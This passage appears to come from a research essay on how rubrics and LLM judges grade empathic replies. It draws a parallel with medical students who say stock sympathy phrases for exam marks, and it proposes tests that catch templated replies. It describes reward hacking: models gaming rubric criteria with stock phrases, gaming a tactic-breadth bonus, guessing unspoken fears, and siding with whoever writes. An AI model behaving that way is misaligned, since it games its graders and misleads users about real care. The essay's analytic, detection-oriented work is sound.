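Empathy can appear in either. *Development and testing of a summative video-based e-examination* describes checklists from Mainz, in Germany, that cover empathy, active listening, eye contact and whether the student "took an open body position". *Exploring the introduction of entrustment rating scales* describes a marking scheme in which a clinical checklist makes up 70% of the mark for a station and communication skills make up 30%. Empathy is one of four communication items, so if they count equally, it is worth 7.5% of the station mark. Acknowledgement carried a third of the weight in the invented hospice rubric,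 so these students have a much weaker incentive to express empathy, although a sympathetic phrase takes only about two seconds to say.

### Sympathy for marks

Laughey, Brown and Finn (2020), in *'I'm sorry to hear that'*, interviewed 19 students at two British medical schools who were training as physician associates, an intensive two-year course that prepares them to work alongside doctors. One student said that the sympathetic statement sounds false in an OSCE, a practical clinical exam, because "it's something you are saying because you have to tick the box". Another got negative feedback for showing no empathy in a mock exam, in a situation where they wouldn't have shown any in practice. A third student's supervising doctor kept correcting them for not telling patients they felt sorry for them. The student thought saying this sounded robotic and that patients would know they didn't mean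 it.

Laughey and colleagues call this discomfort at expressing empathy one doesn't sincerely feel "empathic dissonance". The students preferred to show empathy by listening, getting down to the level of someone in bed, or taking time to explain a treatment. The pressure to put empathy into words also extends beyond exams. One widely taught model of the consultation recommends at least one empathic statement in every meeting with a patient.

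A second study, *Empathy in Medical Education* (Laughey, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021), included nine tutors as well as 13 senior medical students. One student described dropping "oh that must be really hard" into an OSCE to tick a box, and added that everyone is under a lot of stress. One tutor said, "I think you have to be careful not to have stock phrases", and told students to find words that felt right to them.

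The most explicit quota comes from an American school, where Harvey and Stacey (2024) interviewed 23 first-year students and nine educators for *Being kind in unkind spaces*. One student recalled having to give "three examples of empathy in every interview" with a simulated patient. The school also taught a formula, "you feel (blank), because (blank)". Seventeen of the 23 students criticized the statements as forced or formulaic, and eight described empathic dissonance. One mentioned an online joke in which a patient is having a heart attack and the first-year student answers, "Oh, that must be frustrating".

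The formula is a template with blanks, but it requires more than "I'm sorry to hear that" does, because students have to do some listening to fill in the second blank correctly. One educator said that when a student gets it right, the patient feels understood. Another had watched students tell a patient who couldn't stop smoking, "That must make you frustrated", and then keep repeating "frustrated". They missed the problems at work and with a teenage daughter that were making the patient smoke more.

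The educators knew how the statements sounded but defended them as training wheels, which feel awkward at first and become unnecessary once the habit is natural. Ten of the students, including some of the critics, agreed that parts of the training had become more natural or useful. But a phrase can become automatic without becoming sincere. When a good friend couldn't get a breakfast sandwich delivered, one student caught himself saying "I'm really sorry about how that happened" and wondered why he was using his "doctor voice".

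Another student said that practising fake empathy had made him think less of the role of emotions in medicine. This resembles the worry in Claude's constitution that an unhelpful rule could change how a model sees itself, though one student's remark is weak evidence for it.

These three studies can't show how common any of this is. The participants were volunteers, and the same researcher led two of the studies. In the 2020 study, the interviewers asked directly about empathic statements, and Laughey and colleagues acknowledge that the two doctors on the team favoured empathy with real feeling behind it, which may have influenced their analysis. No one compared these students with others whose exams had no marks for empathy. Some would have said "I'm sorry to hear that" anyway, since it is ordinary politeness. But the interviews do establish that some students said it for the marks, knew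 they were doing so, and disliked it.

### What the cameras recorded

Gormley, Johnston and colleagues (2020), in *Scenes, symbols and social roles*, filmed six third-year students at three stations each during a real end-of-year OSCE in the UK. The students had one minute to read their instructions and five minutes with the patient. When they entered, they often looked at the examiner first. They rubbed in hand sanitiser with their arms outstretched at chest height, which the researchers interpret as a display for the hand-hygiene item on the checklist.

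At the chest-pain station, one student asked whether anything similar ran in the family. The simulated patient replied that his father had had a heart attack at 59 and died. The student looked at his notebook, said "OK; sorry to hear that", and asked, "Do you smoke?"

Gormley and colleagues call this lip service. The words alone aren't proof of that, because the death may have been decades ago, and it makes sense to ask about smoking when someone with chest pain has this family history. A kind doctor might say the same thing after looking up and pausing, and an examiner could easily miss the difference. Across the stations, the researchers noticed that examiners gave much of their visual attention to filling in the checklist, so the examiners heard more of the performances than they saw.

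In *How Do Medical Students Respond to Emotional Cues and Concerns*, Zhou, Collinson and colleagues (2013) recorded 40 second-year medical students in practice exams with simulated patients who had irritable bowel syndrome. They marked each point at which the patient expressed or hinted at an unpleasant emotion, then coded whether the student's response left room for the patient to say more or closed the subject.

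The patients gave 354 such openings, almost two a minute, and the students closed down 133 of them, or 38%. They closed down only 13 of 62 when the patient spoke vaguely about a feeling, as in "I am very stressed at work", but 13 of 18 when the patient mentioned an effect on sleep, energy or concentration. When a patient said the pain made it hard to concentrate, the student might reply, "Do you have any allergy?" Students also closed down more openings toward the end of the consultation, which fits with time pressure.

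Most of these students were weak communicators to begin with, since 29 of the 40 had done consistently poorly in earlier exams, although all of them had just had four hours of extra training. The mark sheet gave them little reason to get better at responding to the patient's concerns, which was worth 2 marks out of 36, while communication in general was worth 12 and collecting clinical information 10.

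The coding system measures empathy very differently than a criterion that requires students to name a feeling would. A student could do well without expressing sympathy, because "hmm" or "yeah" counts as making room if it lets the patient continue, and so does "Could you tell me more about it?"

### Which scores match what the patient felt?

Examiners gave slightly lower marks to students who closed down more openings, though the link disappeared in a second analysis. The simulated patients' ratings showed no clear link. But the patients had only three options, from "did not respond" to "responded", and their average rating was 1.7 out of 2, so any link would have been very hard to detect.

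Hepner, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) used a finer scale in *Measuring empathy in OSCEs*. In Geneva, 56 students each spent 18 minutes with a simulated patient, who then rated the student's empathy from 1 to 10. An experienced communication teacher watched the recordings and gave the same kind of overall rating. The researchers also used the coding system from the irritable-bowel study to count how often students acknowledged an emotion or expressed empathy, and they scored body language separately. The table shows how closely each measure followed the patient's rating.

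| Measure | Correlation with the patient's rating |
|---|---|
| Teacher's overall rating | 0.44 |
| Body language and tone of voice | 0.39 |
| Count of empathic responses | 0.27 |
| Student's rating of their own empathy | 0.16 |

The teacher's rating also correlated more strongly than the count with the patients' answers on a longer questionnaire (0.57 versus 0.34). With only 56 students, some of this gap could be due to chance. Even so, counting the right kind of response captured only a small part of what the patients felt. Eye contact, which the Mainz checklists include, was almost unrelated to the patients' ratings (−0.05), while head movement and tone of voice were each modestly related to them (0.35).

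A Japanese study seems to support the use of empathic phrases. Harada, Hirayama and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the empathy of medical students during medical interview training in Japan*, had 36 simulated patients fill in a questionnaire after meeting a student. Several items were associated with feeling that the student had been empathic, including good eye contact and enough time to talk. When the researchers analysed the items together, only "The student used phrases that expressed empathy" independently predicted that feeling.

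This result deserves some weight, because people often want to hear sympathy in words. But the same patients answered both questions together, and those who found a student empathic would be more likely to remember the student's phrases as empathic. Patients also had to judge whether the phrases expressed empathy, so they might well have answered no if a student said "sorry to hear that" while reading a notebook. In some interviews, patients felt empathy even though the student had used no such phrases.

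Overall ratings have a weakness too, because they depend on who gives them. Wright, McKendree and colleagues (2014), in *Examiner and simulated patient ratings of empathy*, tested this with 133 final-year students. At four stations, an examiner and a simulated patient independently rated each student's empathy on a five-point scale. The top grade went to a student who "tunes consistently well" to the patient's perspective and concerns, so the scale didn't require any particular words. Agreement between the two raters was 0.645 out of 1, which is fairly good. It was highest at a station about a colleague's conduct (0.754) and lowest at the station on suicide risk (0.502), where reliable ratings would matter most.

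Students with higher empathy scores also tended to lose fewer points in longer exams with real patients, which different examiners marked, but they did no better or worse at practical skills such as inserting a cannula. The real patients didn't rate the students, so nobody knows whether they felt the empathy that the examiners and actors saw.

### Coaching people with a language model

*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* tested whether people who learn to meet such criteria begin to sound alike. In three four-minute text chats, 968 American adults comforted GPT-4o, which played someone who had trouble at work or whose parent had cancer or had died. The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Between chats, one group got no help, one watched two short videos by a communication expert, one got personal feedback from an AI coach, and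 one got both.

GPT-4o scored the participants on three strengths and three faults. Their overall score was the total for strengths minus the total for faults. The table shows the effect of the AI coach compared with no help, in standard deviations.

| Dimension | Effect of the coach |
|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | +0.59 |
| Validating emotions | +0.47 |
| Showing understanding | +0.46 |
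| Giving unsolicited advice | −0.57 |
| Dismissing emotions | −0.43 |
| Turning the conversation to oneself | −0.22 |

The overall score rose by 0.98 standard deviations with the coach, 0.55 with the videos and 1.26 with both. These are large average effects, but only 21.6% of the people who had the coach alone improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 2.9% of those who got no help.

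GPT-4o also coached people on the same six dimensions, so some of the gain is teaching to the test. The videos totalled 92 seconds but raised scores by half a standard deviation, which suggests the rewarded behaviours are easy to pick up. The researchers therefore asked 150 other people to compare pairs of conversations and choose the one that would make someone feel more heard. They chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time when the scores differed by one point, 73% at five points and 93% at ten.

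The coach raised scores by an average of 2.9 points. The researchers estimate that people would prefer the coached conversation about two-thirds of the time, though the curve they fitted to the choices gives a figure nearer 58%. The improvement seems real, but smaller than the scores alone would suggest.

How empathic people considered themselves explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their scores. The researchers conclude that many people feel empathy without knowing how to express it. That may be right, but the scoring could also miss some of the ways people show empathy.

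### Did the coached replies grow more alike?

For each message, the researchers found the most similar one that another participant in the same group had written about the same trouble, and measured how much the two differed in meaning, with 0 indicating a match. The typical score was a little over 0.4 in both the untrained and trained groups. By the third chat, the coach alone lowered it by 0.011, which could be chance. The coach and videos together lowered it by 0.024, a small but statistically significant change.

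People rarely copied the coach's wording. Of the conversations with the coach alone, 1.3% contained a whole recommended phrase, though 26% contained at least three consecutive words from one of the coach's examples, such as "it sounds like".

The researchers also searched for the template that Gueorguieva and colleagues had found in models' replies. Its short form opens with sympathy, validation or paraphrase and continues with advice, information or more paraphrase. This form appeared in 12.5% of conversations and did not become more common with coaching. But the search could have missed a new formula. The coach discouraged advice and encouraged questions, so someone who learned to name the feeling and then ask an open question every time would be using a formula that didn't match this template.

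So this amount of coaching didn't make people formulaic. But even before any training, the conversations with the highest scores were more alike than the rest. The top tenth scored between 0.35 and 0.38 for distinctiveness, compared with 0.44 for a random sample. When four language models played the supporter, they earned high empathy scores, but their distinctiveness was only 0.18 to 0.20. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because each model faced the same five troubles 20 times, while the human messages came from many different people. Still, the replies that score well on the rubric seem to fall within a fairly narrow range, and people who had received feedback twice had moved only slightly towards that range.

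### How far does the parallel go?

A model gets far more practice than a student. A student may face about a dozen stations in an exam, whereas a developer may train a model on thousands of prompts, with several graded replies to each. Students do have one advantage in gaming an exam, because they usually know roughly what is on the mark sheet, while a model trained with GRPO typically gets the rewards without the rubric.

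Students also go on to meet patients who look hurt, change the subject or start to cry, and a doctor can learn from that. But real patients don't automatically bring out more empathy. In *Impact of simulated patient-based communication training vs. real patient-based communication training* (2024), a study of 146 students, patients rated students as more empathic when the students knew they were talking to an actor than when they had real patients or only believed their patients were real. Perhaps students work harder at empathy when they know it's an exercise. A chatbot in use also gets reactions, but they change its habits only if the developer trains on them, and training on thumbs-up ratings may teach it to agree with users.

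The largest difference between students and models is empathic dissonance, a discomfort that gives students a reason to leave the phrase out. One of the trainee physician associates sometimes did so because it felt robotic, despite being corrected for it. Students also complained, which is how their teachers and these researchers learned of the problem. Nobody can assume that a model has any such discomfort. Even if it did, reinforcement learning would make replies without the rewarded phrase rarer, whatever the reason for the omission.

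Sincerity and attention can also occur separately. One of the trainee physician associates had watched a professional with a patient who was in tears over a cat. The trainee couldn't relate to it, but thought the professional was amazing because he seemed to understand completely. After the patient left, the professional laughed. His empathy was false, as the trainee concluded, but he had apparently given the patient what she needed. The student with the notebook may have been truly sorry about the father's death and still said something that would have suited any patient. A grader who has only a model's text can't tell whether there is any feeling behind it, but can check whether the reply would have suited anyone else.

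## How can a grader tell situated care from a template?

In the medical exams, a teacher's overall rating followed the simulated patients' feelings more closely than a count of empathic remarks did. Training requires a cheaper grader, which needs written instructions.

### Who can grade?

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares experts, crowdworkers and language models as graders. It uses 200 text conversations in which one party described a problem and a person tried to help. The conversations came from four collections, each with its own list of questions, 21 in all. Three communication scholars on the research team and three language models answered every question, while the crowdworkers' answers came mostly from earlier studies. Agreement scores again run from 0 to 1, and small differences between answers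 lower the score less than large ones.

The experts' agreement with one another had a median of 0.58. Agreement with the experts' middle rating had a median of 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.33 for the crowdworkers. A combined rating is easier to match than one person's, so Gemini is close to the experts but not better. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026, and Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) summarizes it similarly. That summary is fair on average, but agreement varied a lot between questions.

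| Does the reply... | Experts with one another | Gemini with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| encourage the person to say more? | 0.62–0.73 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| validate their emotions? | 0.25–0.58 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| show understanding by paraphrasing? | 0.37–0.47 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| suit the conversation and stay on topic? | 0.44–0.58 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| dismiss their emotions? | 0.35–0.51 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

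Gemini did worse than the crowd on the fourth question, which comes closest to testing whether a reply fits the message it answers. Graders would have had little to agree about if nearly all the replies were on topic, but that wouldn't explain why the experts and the crowd did better on the same conversations.

Everyone but the experts had trouble recognizing dismissive replies. When one helper wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts marked the line as dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as everybody's, but a crowdworker marked it as validating. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding.

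In one collection, the people who had described their troubles also rated how the replies made them feel. Across the six questions with such ratings, median agreement with these people was only 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts. Kumar and colleagues warn that crowdworkers may have come closer simply because they and support seekers both rate generously. Either way, a language model that closely matches the experts' ratings is matching ratings that poorly predicted how recipients felt.

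People wrote all the supportive replies in this study, so it can't show whether an LLM judge overrates another model's stock phrases. Chi and colleagues did test two LLM judges on a model's replies, and the judges' agreement with trained raters on soothing was 0.67 and 0.72. Lay readers often missed endorsement, and their agreement with one another on soothing was below 0.3.

### The criteria that graders agree on

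It makes sense for a team writing a rubric to test whether graders agree on each criterion, and to rewrite or drop those that fail. Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026) report figures in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* that suggest which criteria would pass such a test. They cut Reddit posts into fragments, sent the fragments one at a time to two small open models, and labelled more than 6,200 replies with the kinds of support each contained. Three annotators developed the labelling guide by coding shared samples and revising the definitions wherever they disagreed.

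| Kind of support | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Presence (offering to be there) | 0.94 |
| Sympathy | 0.78 |
| Empathy | 0.66 |
| Validation | 0.61 |
| Advice | 0.50 |
| Encouragement | 0.39 |
| Teaching | 0.39 |
| Situational appraisal (helping the person see the situation afresh) | 0.34 |

Reply A to the hospice message opens with sympathy ("I'm so sorry you're going through this") and closes with presence ("I'm here for you"), the two kinds that annotators agreed on most easily. They had the most trouble agreeing on situational appraisal, which requires some understanding of the person's situation. A team that kept only the criteria with the highest agreement could therefore give Reply A a nearly perfect score.

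The pattern has exceptions. Encouragement often consists of stock phrases too, yet annotators disagreed about it nearly as much as about situational appraisal. Agreement on validation was also much lower in a later check, at only 0.16 between two people. One of them found it in 14.8% of replies and the other in 40.7%, while the LLM annotator found it in 54.2%. This may be partly because the definition covers both accepting someone's feelings and agreeing with their conduct. Its examples include "Your feelings are valid" and "you're doing the right thing."

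A reliable criterion can favor Reply B. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, experts agreed well on whether a reply asked the person to say more, which only B does. But a question can also be a stock phrase. One helper asked a lonely person, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" The experts called this weak exploration, partly because it pushed the work of support back onto the person, but the crowdworker gave it full marks.

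### A four-step scale for validation

A rubric can also grade how well a reply validates, not just whether it does. For emotional validation, Chi and colleagues had judges first check whether the reply refers to the person's emotional state, then rate the strength of the validation on a four-step scale.

| Step | What the reply does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers a brief sympathetic phrase with no specific emotion, or gets the emotion wrong | "You're probably overreacting a bit" |
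| 2 | Names or paraphrases a specific emotion | "It sounds like you felt hurt and disappointed." |
| 3 | Says that an emotion the person named, or that is obvious from context, makes sense | "it makes sense that you'd feel frustrated" |
| 4 | Validates underlying emotions, core fears or vulnerabilities that the person hasn't named | "perhaps a worry about whether you can still trust them" |

Reply A reaches step 3 because it calls feeling overwhelmed understandable. A strict judge might give it a 2 because the user never mentioned feeling overwhelmed. Reply B scores 0 because it names no emotion and so fails the opening question. The scale therefore ranks the replies in the same order as the crude criterion "acknowledges the user's feelings", with a wide gap between them.

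B could reach step 4 by adding, "Underneath the anger, it sounds like you're terrified of facing this alone." That may be true, but the user may also feel guilty about the quarrel or be too tired to feel much. The scale puts mistaken emotions on step 1, but a judge can only check the reply against the user's message, which doesn't mention an unspoken fear. The judge would therefore give a plausible but wrong guess the same 4 as a correct one.

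A model could exploit this while making little use of what the user wrote. Fear of being alone or of having failed someone would be a believable guess for most people in distress, so "underneath the anger there's a fear of..." could become the new stock phrase. A safer top step would require the reply to phrase its guess as a question, which the user can reject, and to point to the user's words that prompted it.

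### Does the message call for validation?

Pang and colleagues treat the decision whether to validate as a separate task, whereas most rubrics are based on the assumption that a sad message should get validation. A model reads the conversation up to the user's latest turn and decides whether the next reply should validate. The answer key is what a human listener did in the original conversation.

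In the main test set, listeners had validated after 36% of messages. Llama 3.1 8B chose validation for almost 94% of those messages, but also for most of the others, so only 38% of its choices matched the listeners', barely better than random guessing. GPT-4.1 Nano did about the same when told to reason step by step. The researchers' own classifier, MEGUMI, was more selective. It found 66% of the moments when listeners had validated, and 51% of its choices were correct.

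The answer key has two weaknesses: a listener who didn't validate may have missed a chance to do so, and the program that labelled most of the data read only the listener's reply, not the message it answered. So Pang and colleagues asked native speakers to judge 200 messages, half of which had received validation. The judges agreed only moderately (0.448). Based on the published figures, they thought about two thirds of the messages needed validation, whereas Llama with a plain prompt marked about 96% as needing it.

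These were small models, and a current one may have better judgement. But if a judge labels nearly every message as calling for validation, a developer can't rely on it to detect when a reply should have done something else. The developer would need to test the judge on messages that don't call for validation, such as a practical question from someone who is sad but has already had plenty of comfort.

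### Test 1: attach the reply to someone else's message

The swap test gives the grader a comparison by attaching the reply to other people's messages and grading it again:

specificity = score on the user's own message − average score on other messages

Suppose each of the other messages has a rubric like the hospice message's, with the same three general criteria (acknowledges feelings, validates them, offers support), worth 11 points, and a fourth about the writer's particular trouble, worth 4. Suppose also that a quarter of the other writers are angry, so C's "Of course you're furious" suits them. A judge who reads the criteria literally would give these scores.

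| Reply | Own message | Other messages | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11/15 | 11/15 | 0 |
| A plus "It must hurt that your brother hasn't visited" | 15/15 | 11/15 | 4/15 |
| B | 4/15 | 0 | 4/15 |
| C | 12/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

Stock sentences score the same on a stranger's message as on the user's, so subtracting one score from the other leaves zero. A model rewarded for specificity would gain nothing by including them. However, C scores far higher than the other responses, because taking the user's side against the brother is very specific. "I'm so sorry" also scores zero, even when that is all the person wants to hear.

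For these reasons, I don't expect the test to work well as a reward, but it could be a good way to check a rubric. A developer can run it on one criterion at a time. If the marks for "acknowledges the user's feelings" hardly fall when the developer pairs replies with different messages, the criterion isn't measuring attention to the person.

The swap test for supportive replies is a proposal, but researchers have published a similar test for reward models, which learn from people's choices between replies. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of replies and replaced the original prompt with others from the same dataset. The gap between the two replies' scores stayed centred near its original value. The reward model had apparently learned which replies people like, largely regardless of the prompt.

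The swap test wouldn't work with a grader like that, because B would also keep its score when paired with a stranger's message. So the developer first has to test the grader on replies that clearly fit only one message.

Mao and colleagues also warn against using a simple average over prompts to isolate the part of a score that depends on the reply alone. For two replies, they look for the number *g* that satisfies:

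average of σ(score gap on each prompt − *g*) = ½

The function σ turns a gap into the probability of preferring the first reply. Subtracting *g* therefore leaves the model with no preference, on average, until it is given the prompt. The average gives more weight to prompts that both replies could plausibly have answered. This weighting also makes sense for emotional support, because moving a reply about hospice to an unrelated question would show very little.

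The obvious way to game the test is to repeat details from the user's message. "I'm so sorry that your dad went into hospice on Tuesday, that your brother hasn't visited and that you haven't slept" would make no sense to anyone else, but it only repeats what the user said. Swapping replies among families with a parent in hospice makes this harder, though a reply that repeats enough details will still pass.

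### Test 2: find the message from the reply

In the matching test, a judge reads a reply and ten messages, then picks the message the reply answers. Given Reply A and ten sad messages, the judge could only guess and would be right about one time in ten. With B or C, the judge should nearly always be right. Unlike the swap test, the matching test doesn't require scoring the reply's quality, so a judge's bias toward sympathy can't distort the result as easily.

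This proposal also resembles published work. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a program to predict a language model's activations for a prompt from its activations for a reply. The smaller the error, the more the reply reveals about the prompt. Each training prompt had four different replies, so that the program would learn what they had in common and ignore individual quirks of style.

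The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite good replies, keeping the facts but adding stylistic padding. The program favored the original over the rewrite in up to 87.7% of cases. But when choosing between a reply people had preferred and one they had rejected, it was right only about half the time, no better than chance, so a reply can make clear what it is answering and still be bad.

Lu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the measure adds information that preferences don't contain. Using it while training a reward model raised accuracy on a standard benchmark from 83.2% to 86.8%. But they had to limit its influence for safety questions, where a proper refusal can look off-topic. Some good comforting replies would have the same problem. For example, "I'm so sorry. Tell me about him" may be the best thing to say to a new widow, even though it reveals little about the message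 it answers.

The matching test is even easier to game than the swap test, since the single word "hospice" may be enough to identify the message. A harder version would use ten messages with the same facts but different needs. One writer regrets the quarrel, another wants to know what happens in a hospice, and a third can't stop crying. Repeating the facts wouldn't help, because the reply would have to show which need it was meeting.

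### Test 3: change one fact

A grader can also change the message and see whether the model changes its reply. Fan and Yoon's training method uses paired prompts of this kind for medical questions. We propose applying it to emotional support.

A grader can add to the hospice message that the brother is abroad and can't get a flight until Friday, then ask the model for a new reply. A model that wrote reply A could send it again unchanged. A model that wrote reply B should mention the flight, perhaps by asking whether the user wants to talk to the brother before he arrives. If a model that wrote reply C still says that the brother abandoned his father, this test has caught a failure that the swap and matching tests miss.

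If the model drops the accusation, the result is harder to interpret. It may have noticed the new fact, but it still accused the brother in its first reply, when it knew nothing about his reasons. The developer could also have the brother tell the story: "My sister says I'm dead to her because I haven't visited our dad in hospice." If the model tells the sister she was right to cut him off and then tells the brother she was cruel, it is agreeing with whoever is writing.

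Models seldom write the same reply twice, so some differences will be due to chance. The developer should collect several replies to each version and check whether they differ more between versions than within one. Someone also has to decide in advance how the reply should change. Otherwise, a model could pass by inserting "even though your brother is abroad" into an otherwise unchanged reply.

Changing an irrelevant detail in the user's message can help a grader detect a templated reply. If the user's father went into hospice on Thursday instead of Tuesday, the support should stay the same. A reply that dwells on Thursday is probably copying details without using them.

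### Test 4: read what the user writes next

Since graders predict the recipient's feelings poorly, the recipient's next message might be a better guide. It might contain a correction ("No, it's not about my brother") or something the recipient hadn't said before. This is also a proposal, though RLVER did something similar by having simulated users score conversations.

Two recent studies of long conversations kept the users' messages fixed, so neither could use users' reactions to judge the model's replies. Star and colleagues did this partly because simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) points out that a live test would require careful safeguards, because people would be confiding painful experiences to an experimental system. Fixed messages make comparisons fair, but they prevent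 users from telling the model when it has misunderstood them.

Grading a reply by how much the user writes back would be a mistake. Reply C might get the longest answer ("Exactly, and he did the same when Mum was ill"), because agreement encourages people to go on. A model could also end every reply with "Do you want to tell me more?" and get an answer each time. A short answer isn't necessarily a failure, since "thanks, I'm going to try to sleep" could be the best outcome that night.

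Corrections are more informative, but they favour replies that make no specific claim, such as "your feelings are valid", because users have little reason to correct them. The test is probably most useful for checking guesses. If a model often suggests hidden fears and users often reject them, a developer should stop rewarding it for reaching step 4.

### Test 5: count repetition across replies

None of these tests would detect a model that used the same good idea in every conversation. To detect that, a grader has to compare many replies, as Gueorguieva and colleagues did with their pattern of tactics. Zhan and colleagues use the same ten tactics to measure repetition within a conversation. Their measure, stickiness, is the probability that a tactic in one reply reappears in the next.

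Stickiness was between 0.50 and 0.56 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2, compared with 0.27 for people. BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity in meaning, barely differed between the two groups, at 0.86 for the models and 0.87 for people. Penalising repetition by comparing the meaning of whole texts, as PEER's reward did, may therefore miss this difference.

Reply length may explain part of the gap. In the paper's later tests, human replies averaged 21 words and two tactics, while an untrained Qwen3-4B averaged 75 words and 4.65 tactics. If each reply drew its tactics at random from the ten, stickiness would be about 0.20 for people and 0.47 for Qwen. The actual figures were 0.27 and 0.57, which exceed those baselines by similar amounts, so a fair comparison should account for the number of tactics per reply.

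Zhan and colleagues then trained Qwen with several rewards. All of them included a quality score from a model that had learned from preferences between counselling replies. One added a bonus for novelty, which compares the mix of tactics in the new reply (*Q*) with the mix in the previous one (*P*):

novelty = sum over the ten tactics of *Q* × log(*Q* ÷ *P*)

The bonus was zero if the mix of tactics stayed the same, and it grew as the model turned to tactics it had just neglected. Another version rewarded a spread of tactics within a single reply. An LLM judge scored empathy from 1 to 5.

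| Qwen3-4B | Words | Tactics per reply | Stickiness | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75 | 4.65 | 0.57 | 3.75 |
| Quality | 205 | 6.58 | 0.67 | 4.62 |
| Quality and novelty | 170 | 4.67 | 0.42 | 4.67 |
| Quality and breadth | 197 | 8.83 | 0.86 | 3.49 |

Rewarding quality alone made the replies more empathic in the judge's view but also more repetitive, though replies with more tactics would score higher on stickiness anyway. The novelty bonus is more impressive because it reduced repetition while the number of tactics per reply stayed at its starting level. With a smaller model, it only kept stickiness at its original level. The model gamed the breadth bonus by putting almost nine of the ten tactics into every reply, including a lot of talk about itself.

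Users also tended to be less willing to talk to the model again when stickiness was higher. The correlation was modest (−0.29) and can't show that repetition was the cause.

A novelty bonus could discourage a model from comforting someone twice in a row, even though a person who is still crying may need it. Stickiness is also measured only within a single conversation. A developer who wanted to know whether different people get the same treatment would have to collect a model's first replies to hundreds of users and count recurring sentences and tactics. Counting sentences alone would miss a model that swaps "I'm so sorry" for "my heart goes out to you" but uses the same tactic.

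### Rewriting the criterion

Some of what these tests measure can go into the rubric itself. Here is a replacement for "acknowledges the user's feelings":

> At least one circumstance the user has described shapes what the reply says or asks, and the reply doesn't treat anyone's motives, blame or unspoken feelings as settled when the conversation leaves them open. Words of sympathy don't affect the grade.

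To apply it, a judge answers three questions and quotes the relevant words.

| Question | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which circumstance does the reply use? | None | The father's dying and the quarrel | The brother's absence |
| What would have to change if that circumstance were different? | Nothing | The choice of topics | The verdict on the brother |
| Does the reply settle something the conversation leaves open? | Arguably, "overwhelmed" | No | Yes, "He abandoned your dad" |
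| **Result** | **Not met** | **Met** | **Not met** |

The second question is meant to catch pointless repetition. If the judge can cross out "on Tuesday" and the rest of the reply works just as well, the detail earns no credit. B's question, however, depends on the mentions of the father and the brother.

When someone wants only company, the judge should mark the criterion as not applicable and leave its points out of the total. The judge would have to recognise such messages, which small models would probably do badly. Agreement may also be lower than for a criterion about naming feelings. Developers could help the judge by listing the important circumstances for each message in advance, much as CARE writes a new rubric for every turn.

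In the hospice rubric, giving the new criterion the old one's 5 points would put B first with 9/15, ahead of C with 7/15 and A with 6/15. But A's sentences followed by B's would still get 15/15, because the stock opening would still earn points for "validates them" and "offers support". Removing those two criteria leaves 9 points, of which B gets all 9, C gets 4 and A gets none. Putting A's sentences before B's would then neither raise nor lower the score.

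B could itself become a template. A model might learn to restate two facts from every message and ask which one the person wants to discuss first. Each reply would meet the new criterion and pass the swap test, so a grader could detect the habit only by counting how often it appears across many conversations.
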